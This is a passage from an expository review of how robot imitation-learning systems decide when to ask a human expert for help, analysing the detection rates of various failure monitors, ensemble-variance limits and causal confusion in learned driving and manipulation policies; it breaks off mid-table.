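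Many of those detections came late. In the cloth task, the model's warnings came at 12 seconds on average, in runs limited to about 13 seconds. In the box task, they came at about 22 seconds out of 24. Agia and colleagues argue that consistent failures seldom need urgent action. That is reasonable for a dropped cloth, but an expert who takes over with one second left has no time to finish the task.

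The best model also differed between tasks. GPT-4o did well on the box task, but on the cloth task it raised a false alarm on 95% of successful runs, so Agia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet there and took a majority vote over three prompts. Today's models are much stronger than either, but a user would still need labelled runs of a new task to measure how well a given model monitors it.

The chair trial covered ten successful and ten failed runs. The consistency score detected eight of the failures, the vision-language model detected nine, and the two together detected all ten, with one false alarm. Ten failures are too few to establish a low miss rate, since a monitor that misses a quarter of all failures would still detect all ten about 6% of the time. The trial was also a fairly easy test for the vision-language model. In most failed runs, the chair didn't go under the table because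 it swung round as the robot pushed it, which is easy to see on video.

### Unfamiliar scenes, revised plans and internal features

Other monitors replace the consistency score with a different signal. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares nine scores in a common framework called FAIL-Detect. The most reliable one uses only the observation. A network learns to turn observations from the demonstrations into random noise of a standard size. The score is the squared length of the network's output, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

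This score does not take the learner's action into account, so a wrong action in a familiar scene can raise it only after the action has made the scene unfamiliar. In Xu and colleagues' illustrated examples, the warning comes when a part slips out of the gripper or two arms drop a hammer. They also found that the learned scores sometimes responded more to simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than to the camera images.

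FAIL-Detect's threshold varies over the course of a run, and its guarantee again covers successful runs under the calibration conditions, at most 5% of which should trigger a false alarm. Its monitors were scored by balanced accuracy, the mean of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. The best score for each task averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. If false alarms had stayed at 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean a detection rate of only 57%. But false alarms didn't always stay at 5%, and some monitors flagged nearly every run when Xu and colleagues changed the conditions on the real robots and kept the old thresholds.

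Xu and colleagues also reran Sentinel's consistency score, without the vision-language model, on new tasks. They report a weighted accuracy, in which the detection rate's weight is the policy's success rate. For a robot putting a drink can in a bin, the success rate was 98% and the weighted accuracy was 0.31, so the detection rate must have been about 30%, whatever the false alarm rate was. For placing a square nut on a rod, the same calculation gives a detection rate between about 30% and 43%. Both are far below the 93% to 99% detection rate for erratic failures with the box, so the detection rate on one task is weak evidence of the rate on another.

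In the nut task, the consistency score crossed its warning threshold after 352 steps on average, while a successful run took about 151. The score is a running total and a failed run continues until the time limit, so the total can cross the threshold simply because the run is long. A timer set to twice the usual duration would have caught those failures sooner.

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates for each task separately. Its signal is the average squared difference between the policy's new plan and its plan from one step earlier. On six real tasks for a two-armed robot, this signal detected every failure in five tasks and half the failures in the sixth, folding a towel. These rates were the same for both types of policy tested. The towel policies succeeded in 60% of 20 runs, so "half" probably means four of eight failures.

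Zheng and colleagues explain that the policy's plans for handling cloth vary even when the folding goes well, which makes failures harder to distinguish from normal variation. Their version of FAIL-Detect caught all of one policy's towel failures but also raised false alarms on 92% of its successes. Neither monitor would be much use for deciding when to ask a person for help with the towel.

The average balanced accuracy of 0.95 that Zheng and colleagues report for their own signal also depends partly on the threshold. They tried four settings, and the average rose from 0.51 at the loosest to 0.95 at the strictest. They then used the strictest setting for every monitor in the comparison.

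Policies can drift off course and then keep producing self-consistent actions while making no progress. A signal based on changes of plan can catch such a failure when something unexpected, such as a cup slipping, forces the policy to revise its next movements. If the plan was wrong from the beginning and nothing unexpected happens, there is no revision to detect.

A monitor can also be trained on failed runs. *SAFE* (2025) does this for vision-language-action models, which are large policies that follow written instructions and can attempt many tasks. A small network learns to predict whether a run will fail from the numbers in the policy's last layer. Each training run needs only a label of success or failure, not a record of when things went wrong. The threshold still comes from successful runs, so the guarantee covers only false alarms.

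Each result is an area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one; random scores would give 50%. The better version of the monitor averaged 78% on simulated tasks it had not trained on. Four measures computed from the policy's own output probabilities averaged between 54% and 62%. A gate that relied on those probabilities would miss most failures unless it also interrupted a large share of the successful runs.

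The policy's internal features evidently contained information about failure that its output probabilities didn't reflect. In CoinRun, by contrast, the features apparently contained no information about the coin. But the information can arrive late. *SAFE* shows one run in which the features move into the region typical of failed runs only after the robot drops a pot. A monitor that recognises this region detects that a task is going wrong, which is easier than detecting the decision that will make it go wrong.

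### A gate that adjusts to the expert's answers

All the thresholds so far stay fixed once the robot is at work. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, let the expert's answers change the signal during the run. Their method, ConformalDAgger, places an interval around the learner's proposed action and requests help when the interval is wide. Whenever it receives the expert's action, it updates the interval's half-width *q*:

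new *q* = *q* + (γ / *p*) · (*miss* − α)

Here *miss* is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the miss rate the user will tolerate, γ sets the step size, and *p* is the probability of receiving the expert's action at that step. With α at 0.1, one miss widens the interval nine times as much as one hit narrows it. In the long run, the share of steps on which the expert's action lies outside the interval settles at α, even if the task or the expert changes.

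Unlike the bounds on false alarms, this guarantee limits confident errors. If the interval is narrow and contains the expert's action, the learner's action was nearly right. A large error without a request can therefore happen only on a step where the expert's action fell outside the interval.

However, the limit is a share of all steps, not of errors. With α at 0.1, it allows 1,000 such steps in 10,000. The learner in the opening example made 200 errors in 10,000 steps, so all of them could be confident errors without breaking the guarantee. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the guarantee applies to the long run, while real deployments have a finite length.

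The method depends on an expert who sometimes gives feedback without a request, which happened on 20% of steps in the main experiments. If the expert acted only on request, a narrow interval would produce no requests, and therefore no answers or updates, and *p* would be zero in a formula that divides by it. The unprompted answers serve the same purpose as a random audit of unflagged steps, but they require a lot of work from the expert, who at 20% would have to provide about 2,000 answers in 10,000 steps.

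Zhao and colleagues tested a rule shift, in which the right action changes but the situation looks the same. A simulated robot arm had learned to carry a cup to one place, and the expert then wanted it in another. Under ConformalDAgger, the share of steps with expert input rose from about 20% to about 60%. Under EnsembleDAgger it was about 30%, including 20 percentage points that the robot had not requested, even though the expert's actions lay outside the ensemble's range of uncertainty on practically every step at the moment of change. The ensemble's members had all learned the old destination, so their predictions still agreed. When the researchers moved the robot's starting position instead, an input shift, the two methods performed about equally well.

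A trial on a real arm gave a similar result. The robot had learned to wipe a whiteboard in a straight line, and then the person teaching it switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger's requests for help increased sharply, while those of SafeDAgger and a version of EnsembleDAgger increased only slightly. That version drew three actions from a single diffusion policy, so the trial did not fully test an ensemble.

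### Watching the task instead of the policy

Most of Sentinel's gains came from a component that monitored results rather than the policy's plans. Li and colleagues base their whole gate, Reward-DAgger, on this idea. A general-purpose model monitors the task and estimates its progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gate applies two rules to the recent estimates.

Both rules use a rank correlation between progress and time, which is +1 if progress always rises, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if it has no trend. The drop rule covers the last 75 estimates. It fires if the correlation is below −0.9 and progress has fallen by at least 0.05 from its highest point in that window, as when an object slips from the gripper. The plateau rule covers the last 225 estimates and fires if the correlation is below 0. A robot that keeps missing its grasp will usually trigger it. Neither rule can fire until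 its window is full.

To compare gates, Li and colleagues recorded 200 runs of the same learner on each of four simulated tasks. They used 50 runs to train the gates that needed training and tested all the gates on the other 150. Reward-DAgger reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 on every task. Its best figure on each task was higher than those of ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger and three other monitors, including *SAFE*'s and the best score from FAIL-Detect.

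The miss rate is not reported separately, but a balanced accuracy of 0.96 requires a detection rate of at least 92%, even with no false alarms. At its most accurate settings, the gate therefore missed at most 8% of failures.

Li and colleagues chose those settings from 3,600 combinations using runs with known outcomes, then tested them on other runs of the same task. The competing gates had one adjustable value each, so the comparison somewhat favours Reward-DAgger. In a more demanding test, they chose one combination on four tasks and applied it to two others. Balanced accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on one and 0.4 higher on the other than with settings chosen for those tasks. Settings chosen on a single task transferred less reliably.

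The gate also needed more time to reach higher accuracy. At a balanced accuracy of 0.80, it fired on average about 20% of the way through the time allowed. At 0.95, it took 30% to 45% of that time, depending on the task.

Li and colleagues then used the same settings on a real robot arm, with a human expert taking over by remote control. After two rounds of retraining, the learner's success rate had risen on all four tasks:

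| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one block on another | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 20 runs, so a difference of five percentage points is one run. Like AIM's success rates, these figures measure learning, not detection. A second measure, which comes closer to measuring detection, divides the combined success rate of learner and expert by one plus the share of runs with a takeover. Reward-DAgger scored highest on it in most rounds, but a low score can result from missed failures, late requests or needless ones. A person also judged whether the robot could still have recovered when the gate fired, and the expert did not have to confirm this by finishing the task.

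A progress monitor also makes confident errors. If the instruction is to put the red marker in the cup and the robot picks up an orange one, the monitor's estimate may still rise steadily to 1. The same may happen if the robot chips the cup or knocks over a glass beside it. The monitor would also pass a screw that looks tight but isn't. In each case the monitor misses the same error as the policy, so neither rule triggers a takeover request.

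Scoring runs by outcome can hide the same mistakes. If the success test checks only that a marker is in the cup, a run that chips the cup counts as a success, and the monitor is scored as correct for raising no alarm. A detection rate of 92% therefore means that the monitor flagged 92% of the runs that failed the success test.

The estimates may also be less reliable on tasks unlike those the progress model trained on. Three of the four real tasks had exact or closely related examples in its training data. The learner reached 90% on the fourth, emptying the basket, which is encouraging but only one case.

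The gate has to wait for progress to drop or stall, so Li and colleagues expect that repeated failed grasps may go on for several seconds before it requests help. This delay wastes a little time when a robot is stacking blocks, but with a car, or an arm holding something fragile, damage may be the first sign of lost progress.

### Incident records

All these rates come from laboratories and simulators, where researchers chose the tasks and disturbances. Records of incidents involving robots or driverless cars in service could contain errors that nobody thought to test for. These incidents are recorded because they caused harm, so the records can include failures in which the system never asked for help.

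To classify an incident as a confident error, an investigator has to know whether the system contacted its remote staff before the harm occurred. A crash report that gives only speeds, positions and injuries doesn't show this, and neither does a statement that the car called for assistance, unless it says when. If a car hits a barrier, stops and then calls its operator, it has made a request, but it didn't flag the error that caused the crash. If the car called in time but a staff member gave it the wrong instruction, the gate still worked. Telling these cases apart requires a time-stamped record of the signal, the requests and the replies.

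Even a complete set of such records would not give a miss rate. Suppose two fleets each have 30 harmful failures without a request, but remote staff prevented another 970 after a request in the first fleet and only 10 in the second. The incident files would look the same, although the first fleet's gate missed 3% of these failures and the second's missed 75%. An operator could distinguish the fleets by combining the incident file with the request log, and could estimate how many harmless failures are missing from both records by reviewing a random sample of trips without a request.

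## Why the signal can be low where the action is wrong

The formulas behind the signals explain how confident errors arise, whereas even complete records of trials and incidents would only count them. A gate computes its signal from the observation *o* and the learner's proposed action *a*, so the signal would be the same if the expert's action *e* were different. A low signal is therefore evidence that *a* is right only if some further assumption holds.

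### One classifier and a ring of data

Chernova and Veloso describe a simple case in which a classifier's confidence is misleading. If all the demonstrations of one action lie on a ring, many classifiers will be most confident in the empty centre, far from any demonstration.

To see why, place the demonstrations evenly round a circle of radius 10 and fit a single two-dimensional bell curve to them. The curve peaks at the average of the data, which is the centre of the circle. At a distance *r* from the centre, its height is proportional to

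exp(−*r*² / 100)

The curve's height is 1 at the centre and 0.37 on the ring. A gate that uses this height as its confidence score therefore scores the empty centre 2.7 times as high as the places where the expert acted.

The distance check in the highway experiment guards against this, but it becomes more lenient as the data become sparser because its limit is three times the gap between neighbouring demonstrations. With 60 demonstrations on the circle, the gap is about 1.05 and the limit is 3.1, so the gate fires at the centre, which is 10 units from the data. With only 18 demonstrations, the gap is 3.5 and the limit is 10.4, so the gate does not fire there.

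Even with plenty of data, a distance check can't catch an error close to a demonstration. If the expert steered left at all 60 points but the correct action one unit inside the ring is to turn right, that spot is still well within the limit. The classifier steers left with high confidence, and the gate doesn't request a takeover.

If the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-back demonstrations, the confidence threshold is 0 and the classifier can, in Chernova and Veloso's words, "generalize freely". This switches off the confidence test everywhere, including in places the demonstrations never reached. In one of their sample datasets, two of the three thresholds for a classifier built from bell curves were 0. 1.0% of the points fell below that classifier's thresholds, and it confidently misclassified another 0.4%.

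### What agreement between networks can prove

An ensemble replaces one model's confidence with a comparison between several models. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly how the comparison relates to error. Write *ā* for the average of the members' outputs. Each member's error then has two parts:

*a*ᵢ − *e* = (*a*ᵢ − *ā*) + (*ā* − *e*)

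Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the members' differences from their own average add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

(*ā* − *e*)² = average of (*a*ᵢ − *e*)² − average of (*a*ᵢ − *ā*)²

The squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread. The spread is the variance that EnsembleDAgger compares with its threshold, and it is the only one of the three quantities that does not contain *e*.

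Suppose five networks propose steering angles of 0.30, 0.31, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.30, where positive numbers mean left, and the expert would steer right, at −0.20. The average proposal is 0.30. The networks' mean squared error is 0.25004 and their variance is 0.00004. The squared error of the average proposal is the difference, 0.25. That error is 100 times the tolerance Zhang and Cho used to define an unsafe action, but the variance is about a sixtieth of the tolerance, too low to trigger a variance gate. If the expert would also have steered at 0.30, the error would be zero and the variance would still be 0.00004.

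The identity implies that the members' mean squared error is at least as large as their spread, because a squared error can't be negative. A wide spread therefore means that the members' individual errors are large on average, even if their combined answer is right. For example, proposals of 0.10 and 0.50 average to 0.30, which could be the correct value. But the identity sets no upper limit on the error when the spread is narrow.

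Spread is still a useful signal when the members' mistakes are mostly random. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to reproduce a square wave and found that spread and error rose and fell together fairly closely. In another experiment, they built a training set one example at a time, always adding whichever of 800 random inputs had the widest spread. The ensemble learned significantly better than it did from random examples, which supports using spread to decide when to ask for help.

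Averaging over more ensemble members does not remove bias, which is a systematic error. Krogh and Vedelsby note that the members of a strongly biased ensemble compute very similar functions, and so agree even on inputs outside the training data.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, argue that most popular ways of estimating a model's uncertainty leave out bias. Measuring bias requires the true answer, which these methods don't have. In one of their examples, an ensemble smooths over a rapidly varying curve, so its members agree on the wrong shape. Each network also predicts how noisy the data are, and where the curve is wrong, it overestimates the noise because it treats its own error as noise.

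A gate that used the predicted noise as well as the spread might catch some of these errors, but only where the training data contained correct actions that the networks had failed to fit. It would also request a takeover wherever the expert's actions vary harmlessly. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating uncertainty estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge of the task.

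They also object that a standard ensemble captures only the variation due to random starting weights and the order of the data, not the variation that a different sample of data would produce. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles, finding that randomness in training accounts for most of the variance. This disagreement matters little for confident errors, because even a perfect estimate of the variance would leave out bias.

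### When all the members fail together

If each of five networks is wrong in 10% of situations, and their errors are independent, all five are wrong together in 0.1⁵ of situations, or 0.001%. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why this calculation is usually too optimistic. They studied critical software, such as flight control, where several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority vote of the programs.

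Their model gives each situation *x* a difficulty θ(*x*), the share of all the programs the teams might have written that would fail in it. The model carries over to ensembles if θ(*x*) is the share of networks that would choose a wrong action in *x*, out of all those that the same training procedure could produce from the same demonstrations. In any single situation, *m* members drawn at random all fail with probability θ(*x*)ᵐ. Over all situations, the probability is the average:

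P(all *m* fail) = E[θ(*x*)ᵐ]

For two members, this equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of θ (Popov and Littlewood, 2004, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*). Failures are therefore independent only if every situation is equally difficult. The table compares two cases that both have a mean error of 10%.

| | All situations have θ = 0.10 | 10% have θ = 0.82, the rest 0.02 |
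|---|---|---|
| Two members both fail | 1% | 6.8% |
| Five members all fail | 0.001% | 3.7% |
| Ten members all fail | 0.00000001% | 1.4% |

When difficulty is uneven, adding members helps only slowly, and where θ is 1 it doesn't help at all. If the demonstrations would lead every possible network to a wrong action in 3% of situations, an ensemble of any size fails in those situations.

Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which a typical program fails on one input in 5,000 and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. The system would need 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently. They had to assume how difficulty varies across inputs because there were few data on real programs.

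The figures in the table are upper limits on silent failure, because a variance gate stays silent only if the members also make nearly the same mistake. If two networks swerve left and three swerve right, the spread is wide and the gate fires. Eckhardt and Lee noted that a system can pass a detected failure to "a higher authority", but they conservatively assumed that the authority could not cope and still counted it as a failure. In a learner-gated system, the expert is that authority, so it matters whether the members' wrong answers differ enough to trigger a request.

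The highway experiment has three actions, so five wrong members choosing at random between the two wrong ones would all pick the same one in 1 case out of 16. Silent errors would then occur in about 0.2% of situations in the example, compared with 3.7% if wrong members always made the same error. Steering angles can take any value, so close agreement on a wrong angle would hardly ever happen by chance and suggests a common cause, such as a misleading cue in the demonstrations.

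Ensemble members can also fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided they work in different ways. Popov and Littlewood describe an extension of the model in which teams use different methods, so that what is difficult for one may be easy for another. Suppose that one network uses a camera and another a laser scanner, and that each has a θ of 0.82 in a different tenth of situations and 0.02 elsewhere. They fail together in only 0.36% of situations, compared with 1% under independence. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights can't get this benefit, because they all have the same θ(*x*).

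### A changed rule behind the same observation

The calculations so far assume that the task stays the same. In the cup-carrying experiment, the ensemble's members still agreed after a rule shift in which the expert chose a new destination. A rule shift can also change an action's result, as when a floor becomes slippery but looks the same.

Spread can increase under an input shift, where the learner meets different observations, such as snow-covered lane markings. Training pulls the members' outputs together at the demonstrations but constrains them less elsewhere, so networks with different starting weights may give different answers on unfamiliar inputs unless a shared bias keeps them together.

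A rule shift has no such mechanism. The spread depends only on the observation and the networks' weights, and neither changes when the expert chooses a different destination. In the steering example, the correct steering angle could change from 0.30 to −0.20, and the spread for the same camera image would still be 0.00004.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, apply this distinction to ensembles that predict a numerical summary of the next camera image after a robot acts. They describe the spread of the predictions as information about the inputs, and report that on a simulated slippery floor the spread fell while the prediction error more than doubled.

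A rule shift can still leave traces in later observations, since a block that slides too far soon appears in unexpected places. But an ensemble can detect the shift from these traces only if its members use the part of the input that contains them. In Khan and Šiljak's training data, the current image and the robot's action almost determined the next image, so the networks didn't need the block's earlier motion to predict it, and tests showed that they didn't use it. The members can't disagree about a shift if none of them uses the evidence of it. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help. They suggest that, before relying on an ensemble's uncertainty, users check that its members' inputs contain enough information to identify whatever the members are supposed to be uncertain about. Their evidence comes from one simulated task.

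Comparing the prediction with the image that arrived did reveal the slippery floor, but that comparison is possible only after the robot has acted. It also detects only changes in an action's effects. If the expert wants the cup in a different place, the cup still moves as predicted, and the comparison reveals no error.

### Risk estimates without examples of failure

A gate can also estimate the risk of failure directly. ThriftyDAgger's *Q*, the estimated chance of reaching the goal, is a network that Hoque and colleagues train towards the target

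*g* + (1 − *g*) · γ · *Q*(*o*′, *a*′)

Here *g* is 1 if the step reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, *o*′ is the next observation, *a*′ is the learner's action there, and γ is 0.9999. High values spread backwards from the goal, one step at a time. The formula has no separate term for failure, so the network can learn a low value from the data only through steps that don't lead to the goal.

Suppose the data contain only successful runs. In the ring-and-peg task, a run lasts at most 175 steps, so the correct value of *Q* at every recorded step is between 0.98 and 1. A network that gave 0.99 for every input would fit these data almost perfectly. It would also put the risk at 0.01 when the robot had dropped the ring, and no training example would show that this estimate was wrong.

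Hoque and colleagues deal with this by letting the learner run alone for ten test episodes after every 2,000 steps and adding the results to the data for *Q*. This helps with common failures, but a failure that occurs in one run in 100 has a 60% chance of not appearing in 50 test episodes.

The data also include the learner's unassisted steps in ordinary operation and whether they reached the goal. A silent failure can therefore raise later risk estimates without the expert's involvement, provided that the goal test classifies it as a failure. SafeDAgger's gate lacks this source of information. It predicts differences between the learner's action and the expert's, and Zhang and Cho train its first version only on situations that the expert's own driving reached.

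Hoque and colleagues also tested ThriftyDAgger with only one of its two triggers, variance or risk. The table shows how many runs succeeded with a human available to help.

| What triggers a takeover | Ring on peg, after training | Stacking blocks, during training |
|---|---|---|
| Variance or risk | 20 of 20 | 111 of 120 |
| Variance only | 18 of 20 | 47 of 79 |
| Risk only | 12 of 20 | 23 of 69 |
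| A watching human's judgement | 20 of 20 | 124 of 125 |

When the risk estimate alone decided when to ask for help, 46 of the 69 block-stacking runs failed although a person was on call. When a watching human decided instead, only one run in 125 failed, so earlier requests would probably have saved many of the 46. The comparison also reflects differences between the learners, because each method's requests shaped its learner. Some of the failed runs may also have included a request that came too late.

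Using both signals narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Both can be low if the members agree on a wrong action and the data for *Q* contain no similar failure.

### How a missed error stays missed

Most learner-gated systems, such as SafeDAgger, get no expert label for an error the gate misses, so the learner can make the same mistake again after retraining, with the signal still low.

Labels from other situations may correct the error, but they can also reinforce it. Suppose the five networks wrongly steer at about 0.30 on one road, and the expert answers requests on similar-looking roads where 0.30 is right. If each round of training moves every network's output on the first road halfway towards 0.30, the differences between them halve and the spread falls to a quarter. After two rounds, the spread has fallen from 0.00004 to 0.0000025, but the squared error is still 0.25.

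With a fixed threshold, the learner also makes fewer requests as the spread shrinks everywhere. ThriftyDAgger avoids this by resetting its thresholds to match the user's budget. It continues to make requests based on variance, but makes them where the spread is still widest, which is unlikely to include a road on which the networks agree so closely.

Zhang and Cho argue that SafeDAgger can keep much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if the tolerance τ rises gradually until the learner drives all the time, as in DAgger. But the guarantee also depends on labels from the expert, who in DAgger labels every situation the learner visits. In SafeDAgger, the expert labels only the situations the gate flags. Once τ is larger than every difference between learner and expert, an accurate gate flags nothing, so the learner gets no labels.

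Software engineers face the same loop in back-to-back testing, where they run two versions of a program on the same inputs and investigate only when the outputs differ. Popov and Littlewood analysed the two extremes. If programs that fail together never give the same wrong output, the method works as well as a perfect judge of every output. If they always give the same wrong output, the method never finds those failures. Testing then removes only the faults the programs don't share, so each program improves and the two become more alike, but they still fail together as often as before.

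The worst case works the same way for the five-member ensemble with uneven difficulty. At the start, each member errs in 10% of situations, and all five make the same mistake in 3.7%. If the expert corrects every situation in which the members disagree, and these corrections change nothing elsewhere, each member's error rate falls from 10% to 3.7%. The spread is then zero everywhere, so the requests stop and all the remaining errors are confident errors.

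## Causal confusion: learners that act on the wrong cue

All the members of an ensemble can learn the same mistake if the demonstrations contain a misleading cue. Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the light is visible in the recorded demonstrations. It is on in nearly every frame where the driver is braking and off in nearly all the others, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on will match the driver almost perfectly. But the light is an effect of braking, so when the policy drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, and the car doesn't brake until the light is on. The car therefore keeps going when a pedestrian steps out.

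The example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Causal confusion means learning to act on a cue that accompanied the expert's action in the data but did not cause it. A typical symptom is doing worse with more information. If someone covered the dashboard in the recordings, the same network would have to rely on the road ahead and would drive better.

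### Why the demonstrations give no warning

Researchers usually check a policy on demonstrations held back from training. This check doesn't expose causal confusion, because the expert was driving in those recordings too, so the brake light still followed the expert's braking.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a car waiting at a red traffic light. Suppose that in a 100-step recording the expert is already braking at the start, keeps braking for 60 steps until the light turns green, and accelerates for the other 40. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only at the step where the expert starts to accelerate, so its error rate is 1%. The error rate is 3% for a policy that responds to the light but misreads it in 3% of images. Training therefore favours copying, which also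 scores better on held-out recordings of the same kind.

When the copying policy drives, it copies its own previous action. It starts by braking, so it keeps braking and is wrong on all 40 steps after the light turns green. Its error rate is 1% on the recordings and 40% on the road.

The policy's confidence stays high throughout. In the recording, the expert braked on 60 of the 61 steps that followed a braking step, so a policy that has learned only this pattern gives braking a probability of 98%. It gives the same probability on each of the 40 wrong steps. A gate that requests help when confidence is below 90% never fires, and five networks that have all learned this pattern agree with one another.

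A gate that detects unfamiliar observations has a better chance of catching these errors, because the expert never sat at a green light for 40 steps or drove at full speed to within two metres of a pedestrian. But an image of a car stopped at a green light, taken on its own, does appear in the recording. If the gate uses the policy's internal features, they may also leave out the colour of the traffic light, as the CoinRun learner's features apparently left out the coin.

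### Adding a false cue on purpose

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations. One network also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra input number or as a symbol printed on the game screen. The other received random noise instead of the extra number, or the game screen without the symbol.

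The networks trained with and without the added cue both had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. The learner without the cue approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while the learner with the cue needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the learner with the cue had lower held-out error but also a lower score.

Measurements from MountainCar show why the recordings alone can't separate causes from false cues. The two true causes of the expert's action carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about it, and the previous action, a false cue, carried 0.65. Ranking inputs by how well they predict the action would put the false cue above one of the true causes. A standard statistical test, which measures how much information each input adds once the previous situation and action are known, also failed. The previous situation largely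 determines the current one, so all three inputs added less than 0.03 bits.

The added cue was artificial, but de Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions.

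### Using disagreement to find the right cue

De Haan and colleagues' repair starts by training one network to act on every possible subset of its inputs. They give it a list *G* of ones and zeros, one for each input, and a zero hides that input:

*a* = *f*(*o* ⊙ *G*, *G*)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each input by its entry in the list. The list changes at random during training, so the network learns a policy for each subset of inputs. There are 2ⁿ subsets of *n* inputs, so MountainCar's three inputs give eight.

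The next step is to find the subset that contains the true causes. One way is to run the policies, record the score of each rollout, and estimate which inputs raise the score. The other is to ask the expert. The program collects situations by running policies with random subsets, and ranks the situations by how much the policies disagree:

*D*(*o*) = average over *G* of KL(π_*G*(*o*), π_mix(*o*))

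Here π_*G* gives the action probabilities for one subset, π_mix gives those for the mixture of all the policies, and KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The expert labels only the situations with the highest scores, and the program searches for the subset whose policy best matches those labels. At the traffic light, for example, a policy given only the previous action brakes when the light turns green, while one given only the light accelerates, so the expert's label at that step shows which policy is right.

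In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of rollouts brought the score close to that of a learner without the false cue, and de Haan and colleagues confirmed that the method had identified the true causes. Expert queries closed only part of the gap but took far fewer labels than DAgger. For a similar score, DAgger needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Of the two methods, only rollouts helped in the Atari games.

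The method works best when each input describes one separate feature of the situation. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the score after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Camera images make the method harder to apply. The image encoder in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) outputs 153,600 numbers, far too many to try every subset.

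### Why different random seeds may not help

These policies disagree because some of them don't receive the false cue as input. In an ordinary ensemble, every member receives all the inputs, and only the random seed differs, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The members may therefore all learn to rely on the same cue.

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, analyse a simple version of the problem. A robot learns to pick up a cup, and in every demonstration a bowl stands in the same position relative to the cup. Write *c* and *b* for how far the cup and the bowl are from their usual places, and suppose the robot reaches to

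*w*₁ · *c* + *w*₂ · *b*

In the demonstrations, *c* always equals *b*, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The correct weights are 1 for the cup and 0 for the bowl, but the reverse fits just as well. More demonstrations with the same arrangement won't change that.

Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, changes both weights by the same amount at each step because the two inputs are always equal during training. If the weights start near zero, they both end up near 0.5. If someone then moves the bowl 20 cm and leaves the cup where it was, every member of the ensemble reaches about 10 cm to the side of the cup. If the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, the members' proposals have a standard deviation of only 1.4 mm, so a variance gate is unlikely to fire. If the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, the proposals' standard deviation would be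 14 cm, and the gate would probably fire.

Real networks aren't this simple, and the evidence on how much their seeds matter is mixed. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) describes how a network can learn to rely on a false cue because the cue is easier to learn than the true cause, even if the true cause predicts the action better. All members of an ensemble would share that tendency. But Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that driving performance varied considerably with the starting weights and the order of the data. Some members might therefore depend on a false cue less than others, and their disagreement could trigger a request.

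### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla and colleagues also found causal confusion in a realistic driving simulator without adding a cue. Their policies received a camera image and the car's own speed. In the demonstrations, a stopped car, for example at a red light, almost always stays stopped at the next step. The policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had difficulty starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

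The policy needs the speed reading to judge when to brake or accelerate, so removing it isn't a good solution. Instead, they trained the network to estimate the speed from the image as well as to drive. This encourages it to use visible signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space, curves and traffic lights, and to depend less on the speed reading. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists other remedies, including disturbing the car during demonstrations to record how it recovers.

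Wen and colleagues studied a similar problem in six simulated robots. Each policy received the robot's joint positions but not their speeds, so it needed two successive observations to work out how the robot was moving. Those two observations also revealed the previous action. In all six tasks, the learner's actions were easier to predict from its earlier actions than the expert's were from the expert's earlier actions. Some learners controlling a robot meant to run never got it moving.

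The remedy adds a second network, trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features. The policy is trained to prevent this by removing information about the previous action from those features, except where it also helps predict the next action. The table shows the results for the hopping robot.

| | Error on held-out demonstrations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
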